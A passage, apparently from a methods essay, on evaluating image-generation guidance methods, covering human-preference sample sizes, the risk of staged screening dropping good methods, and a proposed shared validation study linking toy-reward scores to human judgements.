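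If the three judgements on each prompt count as one, 200 prompts give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on a win rate, which is small enough to detect a clear winner. Distinguishing a 52 percent win rate from a tie would take about 2,400 prompts, but a lead that small rarely matters to users.

#### Methods dropped too early

An early stage could remove a method that people would have preferred. Dropping methods with small gains on toy rewards, for example, would have eliminated SVDD, which nearly matched steepest guidance on the preference models. Requiring methods to beat best-of-N is more lenient. Researchers should apply this standard at each method's best setting, because a cautious setting can look weak on a toy reward and still produce the best pictures.

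Testing a randomly chosen dropped method with people helps estimate how often the screening drops a method they would prefer to the finalists. A laboratory learns little from one such test, but results can be combined across papers. If 20 papers each ran one and people never preferred the dropped method, the true rate of such mistakes would probably be below 14 percent.

#### A shared validation study

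A staged design cannot replace the validation study, because only the finalists and one other method get human scores. The finalists have similar scores, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between toy-reward scores and human scores. If the correlation is 0.8 across all methods and the finalists' toy-reward scores vary half as much, the expected correlation among the finalists is only about 0.55, even though nothing is wrong with the toy-reward score.

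Laboratories would do better to share this study. A conference, a public institute or a group of universities could run 20 or more methods every year or two, pay for the human judgements and publish every judgement. Small laboratories could then use the cheap scores within the range of models and prompts that the study covered. Raters would still cost several thousand dollars, and more if the prompts needed experts such as botanists or medical illustrators, but the cost would be spread over every paper that relied on the result.

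Until such a study exists, a laboratory that cannot pay for raters can still publish results on toy rewards if it claims only to show which method is the stronger optimizer.
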